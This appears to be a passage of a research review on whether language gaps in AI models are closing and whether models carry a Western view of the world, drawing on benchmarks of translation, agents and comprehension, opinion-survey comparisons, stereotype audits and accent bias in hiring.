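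Researchers could test this with one multilingual web collection and, say, 20 recipes for turning it into training data, each with its own filters and language shares. They would train a small language model on the data from each recipe, using the same amount of computing each time. They would then pick one recipe by its model's scores on English and translated tests, and another by scores on tests originally written in languages such as Hausa, Tamil and Portuguese. The second choice needs a rule for combining scores across languages. One option is to pick the recipe whose lowest-scoring language does best, similar to how worst-group training focuses on the group with the worst results.

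The next step would be to train large models on the two winning recipes, repeat the runs to allow for chance, and give all the models the same tuning. The final comparison would need native tests that were not used to choose either recipe, because a model tends to look good on the test used to select it. It should also include languages that were not considered in either choice, such as Yoruba, to show whether the benefit extends to them.

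If both methods led to the same recipe, Western benchmarks would be harmless for this decision. If the recipe chosen using native tests did better in Hausa and no worse in English, developers would have been missing an improvement, and better tests would be enough to correct the fault, as the defect view predicts. If it did better in Hausa but worse in English, someone would have to decide how much English performance to give up, and the structural view's concern about who makes such decisions would apply.

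Full-sized training runs are expensive, but developers who already train small models to compare training recipes could help answer part of this question at little cost. They could also score those models on native tests and publish both sets of results. Outsiders could then calculate how native test scores change as Western benchmark scores rise.

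## Are the gaps between languages closing as models improve?

The gaps between languages have narrowed on most tests that researchers have given to successive generations of models, as the defect view predicts. How much they have narrowed depends on the task and how the gap is measured.

### Translating into a language and back

The best evidence of convergence comes from the translation task in M-GATE, the benchmark by Burkert and colleagues. A model translates an English sentence into another language, then translates the result back into English in a separate request without the original. Three small AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compare the two English sentences and rate how much meaning survived. For example, if the original hints at dishonesty while denying it, the back-translation gets full marks for keeping the hint and a middling mark for keeping only the literal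 statement.

With this round trip, the AI judges don't have to read Fijian or Tigrinya. The test also uses the same English sentences for every language, so scores are comparable between languages. As a check, three professional linguists rated 300 of the sentence pairs, and their average ratings correlated well with the AI judges' (0.78), including for low-resource languages.

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026, and fitted a trend for each of three groups of languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the low-resource group, which includes Tagalog, Kinyarwanda and Quechua, rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The average for the high-resource group rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models score about 0.74 in the low-resource group.

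Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect. High-resource scores had little room to rise, so almost any general improvement would have narrowed the gap. Comparing how far each group falls short of a perfect score allows for this. The shortfall went from 0.18 to 0.15 for high-resource languages and from 0.67 to 0.49 for low-resource ones. The low-resource shortfall was therefore 3.7 times as large at the start and 3.3 times as large at the end. By this measure the gap still narrowed, but by much less.

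The trend compares different models, few of which came out before 2025, so its starting point is uncertain. The method can also miss errors. A model may make a mistake when translating out of English and undo it when translating back, or turn a stilted Quechua sentence into good English, though a Quechua speaker would have to read the stilted version. Burkert and colleagues work for RWS, a language-services company, which presumably benefits if customers believe that models still need human linguists, but their finding that the gap is closing runs against that interest.

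The languages with the least web text still lag far behind. Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Translation scores have a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of web text, so a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% counts as much as one from 1% to 10%. The correlation is almost as strong (0.84) without the Indo-European languages, so it does not just reflect how closely a language is related to English.

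Maltese is the clearest exception. It scored about 0.74, although it accounts for only 0.003% of web pages, the same share as Kinyarwanda. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to professionally translated text and long institutional support, since Maltese is an official EU language. Good data can evidently make up for a shortage of web text, which is consistent with the defect view. But Maltese has such data because of its political status, which is a structural cause.

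### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, reports Claude models' scores on Global MMLU, the translated knowledge test from Singh and colleagues. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. An earlier version of the page gave similar figures for older models, using a different translation of MMLU.

| Model | Version of the test | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
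|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Earlier | 94.6 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | Earlier | 96.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Earlier | 97.6 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Earlier | 97.5 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Earlier | 98.0 | 96.7 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Current | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Current | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
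| Claude Opus 5.5 | Current | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Current | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The Yoruba gap has almost disappeared in the best model's current scores, but these are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Professional translators produced the earlier version, and Singh and colleagues found that changing the translation can by itself change a Yoruba score. The current scores also come from models set to reason for as long as they can.

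Comparisons within one version of the test are more reliable. On the earlier version, the relative score in Yoruba rose by nearly 12 points from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7, then stayed level in Sonnet 4. On the current version, the gap varies by model, and Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four, still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English.

For GPT-5, OpenAI reported results in 13 languages besides English. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the reasoning version did marginally better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model in Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in French, German and Spanish. This is a very small step towards convergence. If OpenAI and Google have published equivalent tables for GPT-6 and Gemini 4, they are not easy to find. For its open model Gemma 4, Google gives a single multilingual average of 88.4%, up from 70.7% for Gemma 3. The average cannot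 show whether the gap between languages narrowed.

Gaps between languages were far wider a few years ago. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes results on questions translated into African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English and 6.1% in Amharic, and the later GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% and 42.7%. In Hausa, the score rose from 26.1% to 58.5% between the same two models.

Near-equal scores in two languages on a translated knowledge test are good evidence that a model understands questions in both, but weaker evidence that it can write in both. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that the written reasoning of several models was almost always in English, whatever the language of the question. A model can therefore read a question in Yoruba, work out the answer in English and pick option C without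 writing a sentence in Yoruba.

They also compared the test scores of six versions of open models with their user ratings on LMArena, a site where people judge chatbots' answers. Scores on a translated mathematics test closely followed the models' scores in English mathematics (correlation 0.94) but were unrelated to the user ratings (−0.09). Scores on round-trip translation followed the ratings closely (0.94). The exact figures mean little because the comparison covered only six versions and seven well-resourced languages, but a model can still improve on translated mathematics by getting better at mathematics.

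### Points and errors

Whether a gap has closed also depends on whether one counts right answers or wrong ones. Suppose an old model and a new one take the same test in English and in Amharic:

| | Correct in English | Correct in Amharic | Gap in points | Errors per 100 questions | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 60% | 20 | 20 and 40 | 2 |
| New model | 95% | 85% | 10 | 5 and 15 | 3 |

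Amharic speakers now get 15 wrong answers per 100 questions, down from 40, and the gap with English has halved in percentage points. But they now get three times as many wrong answers as English speakers, up from twice as many.

Both measures are correct, but they have different uses. The gap in points gives the number of extra failures that Amharic speakers experience, which matters most for estimating total harm. The ratio of errors is a better guide to whether a product that is reliable enough in English is also reliable enough in Amharic. The ratio can mislead when errors are very rare, since 0.3% is three times 0.1% but few users would notice the difference.

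Anthropic's scores are relative to English, so they do not show how many times more errors a model makes in another language. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, a relative score of 87.0% in Yoruba would mean it answered 78.3% correctly and made more than twice as many errors. Readers cannot calculate the actual ratio because the table omits the raw English score.

### Several generations on one test

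A few studies have tested older and newer models from the same family on the same questions. Skorobogat and colleagues built a harder round-trip test called Lost in Translation, or LiT. A model translates each of 200 texts from English through four languages in a row and back into English. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. An AI judge subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text needs at least 80 points out of 100 to pass, so a single critical error fails it.

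The best model on this test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97.0% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages, 78.5% on the African chain and 40.0% on the South American one. It averaged 59.2% over the last two chains, compared with 32.0% for the next best model, Gemma 4 31B. Because errors accumulate, long chains exaggerate the gaps a user would meet in one language. If each of the five translations preserved 95% of the meaning, about 77% would be left at the end. The South American failures probably come mostly from Quechua and Guarani, which also scored only about 0.3 on M-GATE.

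AfroBench-Lite covers seven tasks, such as reading comprehension and mathematics, in English and 14 African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives results for older models. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. Its gap was 3.4 points in working out what a user wants and 22.5 points in mathematics. The averages are not entirely reliable. On English reading comprehension, GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 and Gemma 2, a generally weaker model, scored more than 93, so the marking may have rejected some good answers.

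The third test, MultiBLiMP, covers grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested models on pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ by one inflection, such as a verb ending, and a model is right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Older and newer model | Score in English or high-resource languages | Score in low-resource languages | Gap in points |
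|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroBench-Lite | Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 27B | 80.6 → 79.5 | 43.5 → 52.6 | 37.1 → 26.9 |
| LiT | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 89.0 | 1.0 → 32.0 | 71.7 → 57.0 |
| LiT | Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 80.0 → 89.5 | 1.2 → 28.0 | 78.8 → 61.5 |
| LiT | GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | 87.5 → 89.8 | 5.5 → 18.8 | 82.0 → 71.0 |
| MultiBLiMP | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 98.6 → 98.9 | 66.7 → 68.6 | 31.9 → 30.3 |

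The gap narrowed in every row, and by at least 10 points in the first four. The newer Qwen model is much larger than the older one, so some of its gain may come from size. LiT's pass mark also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a text that improves from 78 to 81 points goes from failing to passing.

Grammar improved much less. The gap between the seven best-resourced languages and the 36 with the least web text narrowed by less than two points between the two Gemma generations, and by about two points between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5. That lowest group is a poor guide to what users experience because it includes dead languages such as Gothic and Hittite, which developers have little reason to work on. In the next group up, which includes Gujarati and Welsh, Qwen's score rose from 81.1% to 86.4%, and the gap to the best-resourced languages fell from 16 points to under 12.

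These grammar scores are for models before they were tuned as chatbots. Between generations of the tuned versions of Gemma, the score fell from 95.2% to 91.8% in the best-resourced languages and from 61.7% to 61.1% in the least-resourced ones. The gap narrowed by almost three points, but no group of speakers was better served, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if the lower score has risen.

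### Buying a ticket in Urdu

People increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps instead of answering one question. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on six working websites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal. Each site is available in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic, with the same code and equivalent data in every language. The agents received 450 text-based tasks per language, and software checked whether they gave the right answer or left the site's database in the right state.

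| Tasks completed (%) | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | 72.4 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |

GPT-6 Luna had larger gaps than GPT-5.6 Luna between its English score and its scores in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, and a slightly smaller gap in Amharic. It failed 32.0% of the tasks in Urdu, almost twice its English failure rate of 16.4%. A newer model does not automatically have smaller gaps, though this is one pair of models on one test, and a difference of two or three points could be chance.

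Monjur and colleagues also ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, and none was its developer's strongest model. The reasoning setting probably matters, because Burkert and colleagues found that switching reasoning on improved translation in all 27 of their comparisons. Monjur and colleagues' results are a fair guide to cheap, fast agents, but they do not show how well the best agents would do.

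Long tasks can turn a small gap between languages into a large one. In one Bengali shopping task, an agent found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item over the buyer's price limit. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time in English and 97% of the time in Bengali, and any mistake ruined the task, it would complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time in English and 54% in Bengali. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, which reduces the effect. Even so, a model could score almost equally in two languages on single questions and still be much less useful in one of them on long tasks.

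Two results from the same study favour the defect view. Gemini's gap in Hindi was only 1.5 points, so large gaps are not inherent in the task. When Monjur and colleagues trained two open models on 90 tasks in each language, both models improved in all five languages, and least in English. The training and test tasks used the same websites, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to unfamiliar ones.

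### When only the document is in another language

A nurse might ask a chatbot in English about a report written in Amharic. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) measures how much comprehension a model loses in such cases by keeping the question and the expected answer in English and changing only the language of the article. The study used 150 articles in up to 18 languages and tested five models from different companies.

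On the more demanding questions, the models averaged 0.456 for word overlap with the expected answers when the article was in English. The average was 0.078 lower, or about 17%, across 16 less-resourced languages, from Icelandic to Fon, a language of Benin. But it was also 0.061 lower for Portuguese, which has plenty of web text. On average, the less-resourced languages scored only 0.016 below Portuguese, and Swahili scored above it.

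Most of the loss therefore comes with the move from English to any other language. Some of it may be an artefact of the scoring, because a model that reads an English article can reuse its exact words, while one that reads Portuguese has to translate and may choose a synonym that earns no credit. Consistent with this explanation, the largest losses came on questions that asked the model to find or reorganise stated facts, where exact wording matters most. Human raters provided some independent evidence of a real difference. When they preferred one of two answers, they chose the one based on the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if language made no difference.

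The articles came from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose members translate them into more than 1,000 languages. Few other sources offer the same text in so many languages, but for some of these languages, such publications may also make up much of the models' training data. If so, the gap would be wider for other kinds of text, such as leases or medical reports. Da Silva and Eicher found a slightly larger gap for articles published after the models' training data ended. Their study measures the gap for only one set of models, so it can't show whether the gap is closing.

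### How to test for convergence

The studies disagree partly because they use different tasks, languages and models. To settle whether the gaps are closing, researchers would have to give each new generation of models the same private tests, written originally in each language. Keeping the questions private would prevent leaks into training data, and reusing them would make the results comparable across generations.

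The grammar half of M-GATE already has some of these features. Professional linguists, most of them native speakers, wrote 100 sentences for each language, and Burkert and colleagues keep them private. Scores in Nepali have risen across successive models. But each language has its own sentences, chosen to be as hard as possible, so nobody can tell whether 70% in Nepali is better or worse than 70% in Finnish. Testing native speakers on the same sentences would give each language a baseline.

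The questions would have to be hard enough that the best models do not score near 100% in English, or the ceiling effect would return. In each round, researchers should test cheap models as well as the best ones, at the same reasoning setting, and publish the number of errors in each language. The questions are hard to keep private, because testing a model over the internet means sending them to the company that runs it. Burkert and colleagues note that some companies do not promise to keep them out of training. Researchers could replace a fifth of the questions each year and give the new ones to older models too, so the results stay comparable.

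Comparing languages that developers report on with languages they don't could also help to separate the two views. Anthropic's published table includes Yoruba, for example, but not Igbo, another major Nigerian language. Researchers could match such pairs by the amount of web text available and track the gaps for both over time. If the gaps close at the same rate, general progress is reaching people whether or not developers report on their language. If they close mainly for the languages in the published tables, improvement depends on which languages companies choose to measure.

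## Do models carry a Western view of the world?

A model can be equally fluent in English and Yoruba and still describe Nigerians as an outsider would. Accuracy tests rarely reveal this, because many questions that depend on a person's outlook have no right answer. Researchers instead look for patterns in the places a model favours, the opinions it gives and the kinds of people it puts in its stories.

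### Twenty million forced choices

Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) describe the largest such audit in *The silicon gaze*. Between March and May 2025 they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions that each offered a choice between two places, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They instructed the model to pick one and reply with only its name. The audit covered 197 countries, along with states, cities and neighbourhoods in the United States, Britain and Brazil. Its 311 comparisons ranged from which place is more politically stable to which has smellier people.

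For some questions, models tend to pick whichever place comes first, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. A country gains a point if the model picks it both times and loses a point if the model picks it neither time. If the answer changes with the order, neither country scores. For example, if a model consistently picks Ghana over 40 countries and 130 others over Ghana, and changes its answer for the remaining 26, Ghana scores 40 − 130 = −90, on a scale from −196 to 196. If the model answered at random, about 95% of countries would score between −20 and 20, so a score of −90 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

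The score does not show how strong a preference is, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time. At that setting, a model that would normally choose Germany over Brazil 60% of the time chooses Germany about 98% of the time, so a mild preference can earn the same point as a strong one.

When asked where people are smarter, the model ranked every high-income country in the top group, along with China and India. Apart from Tunisia and South Africa, African countries ranked in the middle or lower, and Chad came last. Within Brazil, São Paulo ranked far above Amazonas. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model tended to rate people in whiter or richer neighbourhoods as more beautiful. These results suggest that the model favoured wealth and publicity as much as it favoured the West.

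### Five types of bias

Kerche and colleagues sort the patterns they found into five types.

| Type | How it is supposed to work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model has read little about a place and ranks it low | France comes first for bread, and much of Africa ranks low despite its own baking traditions |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often appear together | Rich countries rank as "smarter" |
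| Averaging | The model reduces many accounts to one popular image | Iran comes first for poetry |
| Trope | The model recycles a cliché | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", has the best "vibes" |
| Proxy | The model replaces a vague quality with something countable | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because they have many start-ups |

They present this typology as their own interpretation and say that the types overlap. They did not compare the rankings with outside statistics or with the model's training data, which OpenAI has not released. As it stands, the typology can explain almost any result. For example, they attribute Western Sahara's last place for musicians to a shortage of text, but they attribute Nigeria's place near the top to patchy coverage, which they say let a few famous artists raise its ranking.

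Researchers could test these explanations on a model whose training text is public. They could count how often words such as "clever" appear near each country's name and check whether the counts predict the rankings. They could then add text about Sahrawi guitar music, retrain the model and see whether Western Sahara ranks higher.

### Is the bias beyond correction?

Kerche and colleagues conclude that bias is "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative AI". Their audit did not test any correction, so it cannot establish this, and one of its results suggests otherwise. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting questions, such as which people are uglier or lazier, and rarest for questions about whole societies, such as which country is safer. Kerche and colleagues suspect that preference tuning explains the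 difference. If they are right, OpenAI had already changed how the model answers some of these questions, though the underlying associations may remain.

A weaker version of their claim, that a model will always absorb some associations from its training text, is convincing because no collection of human writing is neutral. But this does not mean that every model must rank Chad last for intelligence. Kerche and colleagues themselves recommend that companies pay to digitise local archives and that models judge a people's character only on clear evidence. They expect such measures to reduce the harm but not to remove its structural causes.

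The audit's design also limits its conclusions. All the questions were in English. The instruction to pick one place discouraged the model from declining to answer, which is the best reply to a question about which nation is smarter. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without that instruction, it listed several, mostly Western, and explained that the answer depends on one's criteria. They compared the small model with the larger GPT-4o on only one question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly, and the two differed in about 3% of choices. Both models are now old. Some rankings may be partly accurate, since countries do differ in safety.

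The audit is still strong evidence that one widely used model consistently associated wealth with intelligence, and whiteness and wealth with beauty. Such associations matter most when software uses a model to rank or select people or places without showing anyone the model's reasoning. The audit doesn't show what current chatbots say in ordinary conversation, or that the model exaggerated the bias in its training text. In the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, Graham says that AI amplifies such biases, but the researchers would have had to measure the bias in the training text to know that.

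### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Surveys allow a more direct comparison, because people have answered the same questions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They put the questions to a model made by Anthropic, where they worked, and compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it.

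Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are. The score is 1 if the percentages are identical and 0 if the model and the country have no answers in common. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The last column below is a simplified calculation that counts everyone who did not choose the economy as having chosen democracy.

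| | Chose "a strong economy" (%) | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| United States | 41.2 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1 | 0.22 |

Of these three countries, the model is closest to the United States, but it is far more one-sided than Americans. Across all the questions, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because most of the model's training text was in English and most of its human raters were North American.

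Other researchers found a similar leaning in OpenAI's models. Atari and colleagues (2023) compared GPT models with the World Values Survey and psychological tests, and Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT with survey data from 112 countries. They describe the models' outlook as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

A high similarity score can also be an accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for every country were close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly all of six cultural dimensions, and far from the real survey values. A model that always gives middling answers will match whichever countries are near the middle, even if it contains no information about them.

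### When the format matters more than the country

The scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either the number of an answer or its full text. Neither change affects what the question means.

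On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of the 15 countries in the comparison had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved the models' answers by more than that. With four options, each step is a third of the scale. If reversing the order of the options moved a model's answers one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions, its average would shift by more than 0.114. A researcher who used only one format could mistake the effect of that format for a cultural difference.

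Khan and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier study in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not hold up when models could choose indifference. The silicon gaze audit offered no such option, so some of its rankings might weaken in the same way. When the audit's researchers repeated a question word for word, 97% of answers stayed the same, but that does not show whether the answers would change in a different format.

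Models may still have a Western leaning despite these results, and several teams found one using different questions. But a single similarity score, especially from only one format, is poor evidence that one model is more Western than another or that a new version has improved. Researchers should at least vary the wording, the order and the set of options, and report how much the score changes.

### Answers that change with the language

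A model with one fixed Western outlook would give much the same opinions in every language. Durmus and colleagues found roughly this in 2023. When they asked a model their questions in Russian, its answers were not most similar to those of Russians. A journalist at The Argument, an online magazine, asked several chatbots the same questions in several languages and found liberal values "remarkably consistent" across the chatbots.

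Other studies found larger shifts. *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports on research in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models put more weight on autonomy when asked in English and on social harmony when asked in Chinese. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models asked in English gave more severe assessments of a friend's depression and were more likely to recommend a therapist than when asked in Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar difference between groups of people. A bilingual user could therefore get different advice about the same friend depending on the language she used.

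The language of a request can also bring in cultural assumptions that the user never mentioned. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health and business, with no reference to any culture, and put them to five open models in six languages. They translated the replies into English and asked an AI judge which culture each reflected. For most replies, the judge picked the culture associated with the original language. In another test, replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were worse than replies in English, so a reply could be both more local and less useful. The models were small or medium-sized, and the judge may have recognised traces of the original language in the translations.

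*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of the language with the effect of the model. The study tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration and gender. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. Software then measured where the neutral passages fell between the model's passages for and against.

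Only 12% of the total variation in these neutral points was systematic. Language and its interaction with the topic accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, or about 7% of the total, while the choice of model accounted for only 12% of the systematic variation. The other 88% of the total variation was between passages on the same topic, in the same language and by the same model, and much of it came from differences in how the request was worded.

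Amayuelas and colleagues found that no language consistently leaned one way. Two languages that differed on one topic could agree or reverse positions on another, and the pattern matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance. This counts against the idea that a model takes on a Chinese outlook when someone writes to it in Chinese. It need not contradict the finding in The Argument, because a model's neutral text could shift between its own two sides while remaining liberal in every language.

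The models also shared much of the pattern. Each model's results correlated at 0.61 with the average of the other ten, although the developers were American, Canadian, French, Chinese and South Korean. This suggests a common cause, such as shared web text, more than an effect of ownership. The translated prompts might be another common cause, since every model received the same ones. Replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of language, but confirming this would require a second set of translations.

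### Values in real conversations

Most of these studies used questions researchers had made up. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead analysed 309,815 anonymised conversations in which people had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly across three versions of Claude and the 20 languages most common on its website. Claude labelled each of its replies with the values it expressed, from a list of 339 that included encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then grouped values that tended to appear together into four scales.

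Claude's replies still differed between languages after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and praise, and most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

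A divide between the West and everyone else does not easily explain why Russian sits beside English. The four scales together captured only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude also did the labelling, and may judge warmth or rigour differently in different languages. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences or how much of the variation is desirable. A warmer reply in Hindi may suit Hindi conversation, or Anthropic's training for rigour may work less well in Hindi. To find out, researchers would have to ask Hindi speakers which replies they wanted and check whether the warmer ones led to worse decisions.

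### Stereotypes in ten languages

Stereotypes show why adapting to a language is not always good. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories written by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified a situation, such as a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and the model made up the rest. The researchers then looked for traits that appeared together at least twice as often as expected. For example, if 10% of all characters but 29% of non-binary characters worked in the arts, those two traits would appear together 2.9 times as often as expected.

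Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in Britain which of these associations were harmful. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the panel judged harmful, and larger or more capable models did no better than others. All 23 models put non-binary characters disproportionately in creative jobs, and the researchers list 12 that disproportionately made characters in business, finance or law Jewish. Yet Claude Opus, one of the models tested, had scored 99.7% on a standard multiple-choice test of bias, so models are evidently better at recognising a stereotype in a question than at keeping it out of a story.

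In about half of the cases where a model produced a harmful association, it did so in only one or two languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education, while models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Models produced fewer harmful associations about the majority group among a language's speakers and more about local minorities, with some exceptions. A developer who tested only in English would miss many of these associations.

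The British panel probably missed some too. Its members could not be expected to recognise every insult that matters in India or Egypt, and the ten languages included none from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. Calling a story harmful is also a judgement about its fairness rather than its accuracy. The panel objected to stories that gave poor characters little schooling, although income and schooling are related in real life.

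### Whose values should a model match?

If models adopt local prejudices along with the local language, making them agree with local people cannot be the only aim. For example, Durmus and colleagues used the survey statement that men make better business executives than women. In a country where most people agree with that statement, a model could raise its similarity score by agreeing too.

National averages also hide disagreement, so a chatbot cannot use them to determine what an individual user thinks. Suppose a chatbot had to tell each user in Russia whether democracy or the economy matters more. If it always chose the economy, it would agree with 83% of people, and the rest would never hear their own view. If it varied its answer to match the national split, everyone would sometimes hear their own view, but it would agree with users only about 72% of the time. In Turkey, where opinion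 is almost evenly divided, the chatbot would agree with users about half the time with either method.

When opinions are contested, a better goal is to describe accurately what people believe and why. Advice is harder because the chatbot has to recommend something. Advice about depression might reasonably depend on whether a therapist is available and whether the person's family would help. The chatbot can't tell either from the language of the question, but it could ask. A developer still has to decide when local custom should give way to principles such as equal treatment of women. Anthropic's published principles for Claude do not specify how its values should vary between languages, and the company says that deciding this would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

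Telling a model which country to represent does not reliably solve the problem. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would answer, its responses became more similar to Russians' overall. But it exaggerated Russian disapproval of sex between unmarried adults, giving "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% when only about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, the same share as Americans. Khan and colleagues note that Tao's team found such prompts helped for some countries but did nothing or made matters worse for others. When Khan and colleagues ran their own tests, even optimised prompts gave erratic results.

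Narrower instructions may work better. In *StereoTales*, forbidding stereotypes reduced harmful associations, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

Tuning can change the opinions a model expresses, since it moved several earlier models closer to American views. It is less clear whether tuning can make a model's outlook fairer. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reviewed 20 papers from that year, several of which reported success. One team reduced culturally insulting replies by training on feedback from people in the cultures concerned, and another improved scores on cultural tests with 430,000 synthetic examples. But Bhandari found that many of the papers did not clearly define bias or identify whom it harmed, so it is hard to judge whether the tuning helped anyone.

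Better scores on cultural knowledge are also not enough if a model treats each culture as having only one answer to a question. Bhandari describes CulturalBench, a test covering 45 regions in which some questions have more than one right answer. On those questions, models tended to choose the most stereotypical answer. They got less than 62% of the test's harder version right, compared with 92% for people.

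## Harm and benefit in hiring, speech recognition and medicine

Whether an unequal system harms anyone depends on what people use it for and what they would have done without it. A stereotype in a short story written by an AI model may do little damage, but a similar one can keep people from getting jobs if an employer uses the model to rank applicants.

### Accents and job applications

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Washington reported a test in which models from Google and OpenAI scored the same scripts read aloud in five English accents. The models generally ranked Chinese and Nigerian speakers lowest. Because the words were the same, the difference must have come from the voices or the recordings.

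Other tests suggest that the effect depends on the model and the task. *VIBE* (2026) examined how much audio models' answers change with the speaker's accent. In a check with 24 speakers, the answers differed about four times as much between accents when the models gave advice as when they reviewed job candidates. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), an AI judge rated models' replies to people with different accents and found no significant overall difference in quality. But when it had to choose between two replies, those to Eastern European speakers lost to those for every other accent. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine audio models were fairly robust to demographic differences between speakers, and more sensitive to language and to the order of the answer options.

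Even a small preference matters in hiring, because candidates compete for a limited number of places. If five equally good candidates apply for one job, and the model always scores one of them a tenth of a point lower because of their accent, that candidate will never come first.

An accent can lower a speaker's score because the model transcribes the words incorrectly and marks down the garbled answer. The model may also recognise every word and still score one voice lower than another. Researchers could separate these causes by giving the model a correct transcript along with the recording. If this closed the gap in scores between accents, better speech recognition would fix the problem. Otherwise, the voice itself would be affecting the score, and an employer could avoid this by giving the model only the transcript.

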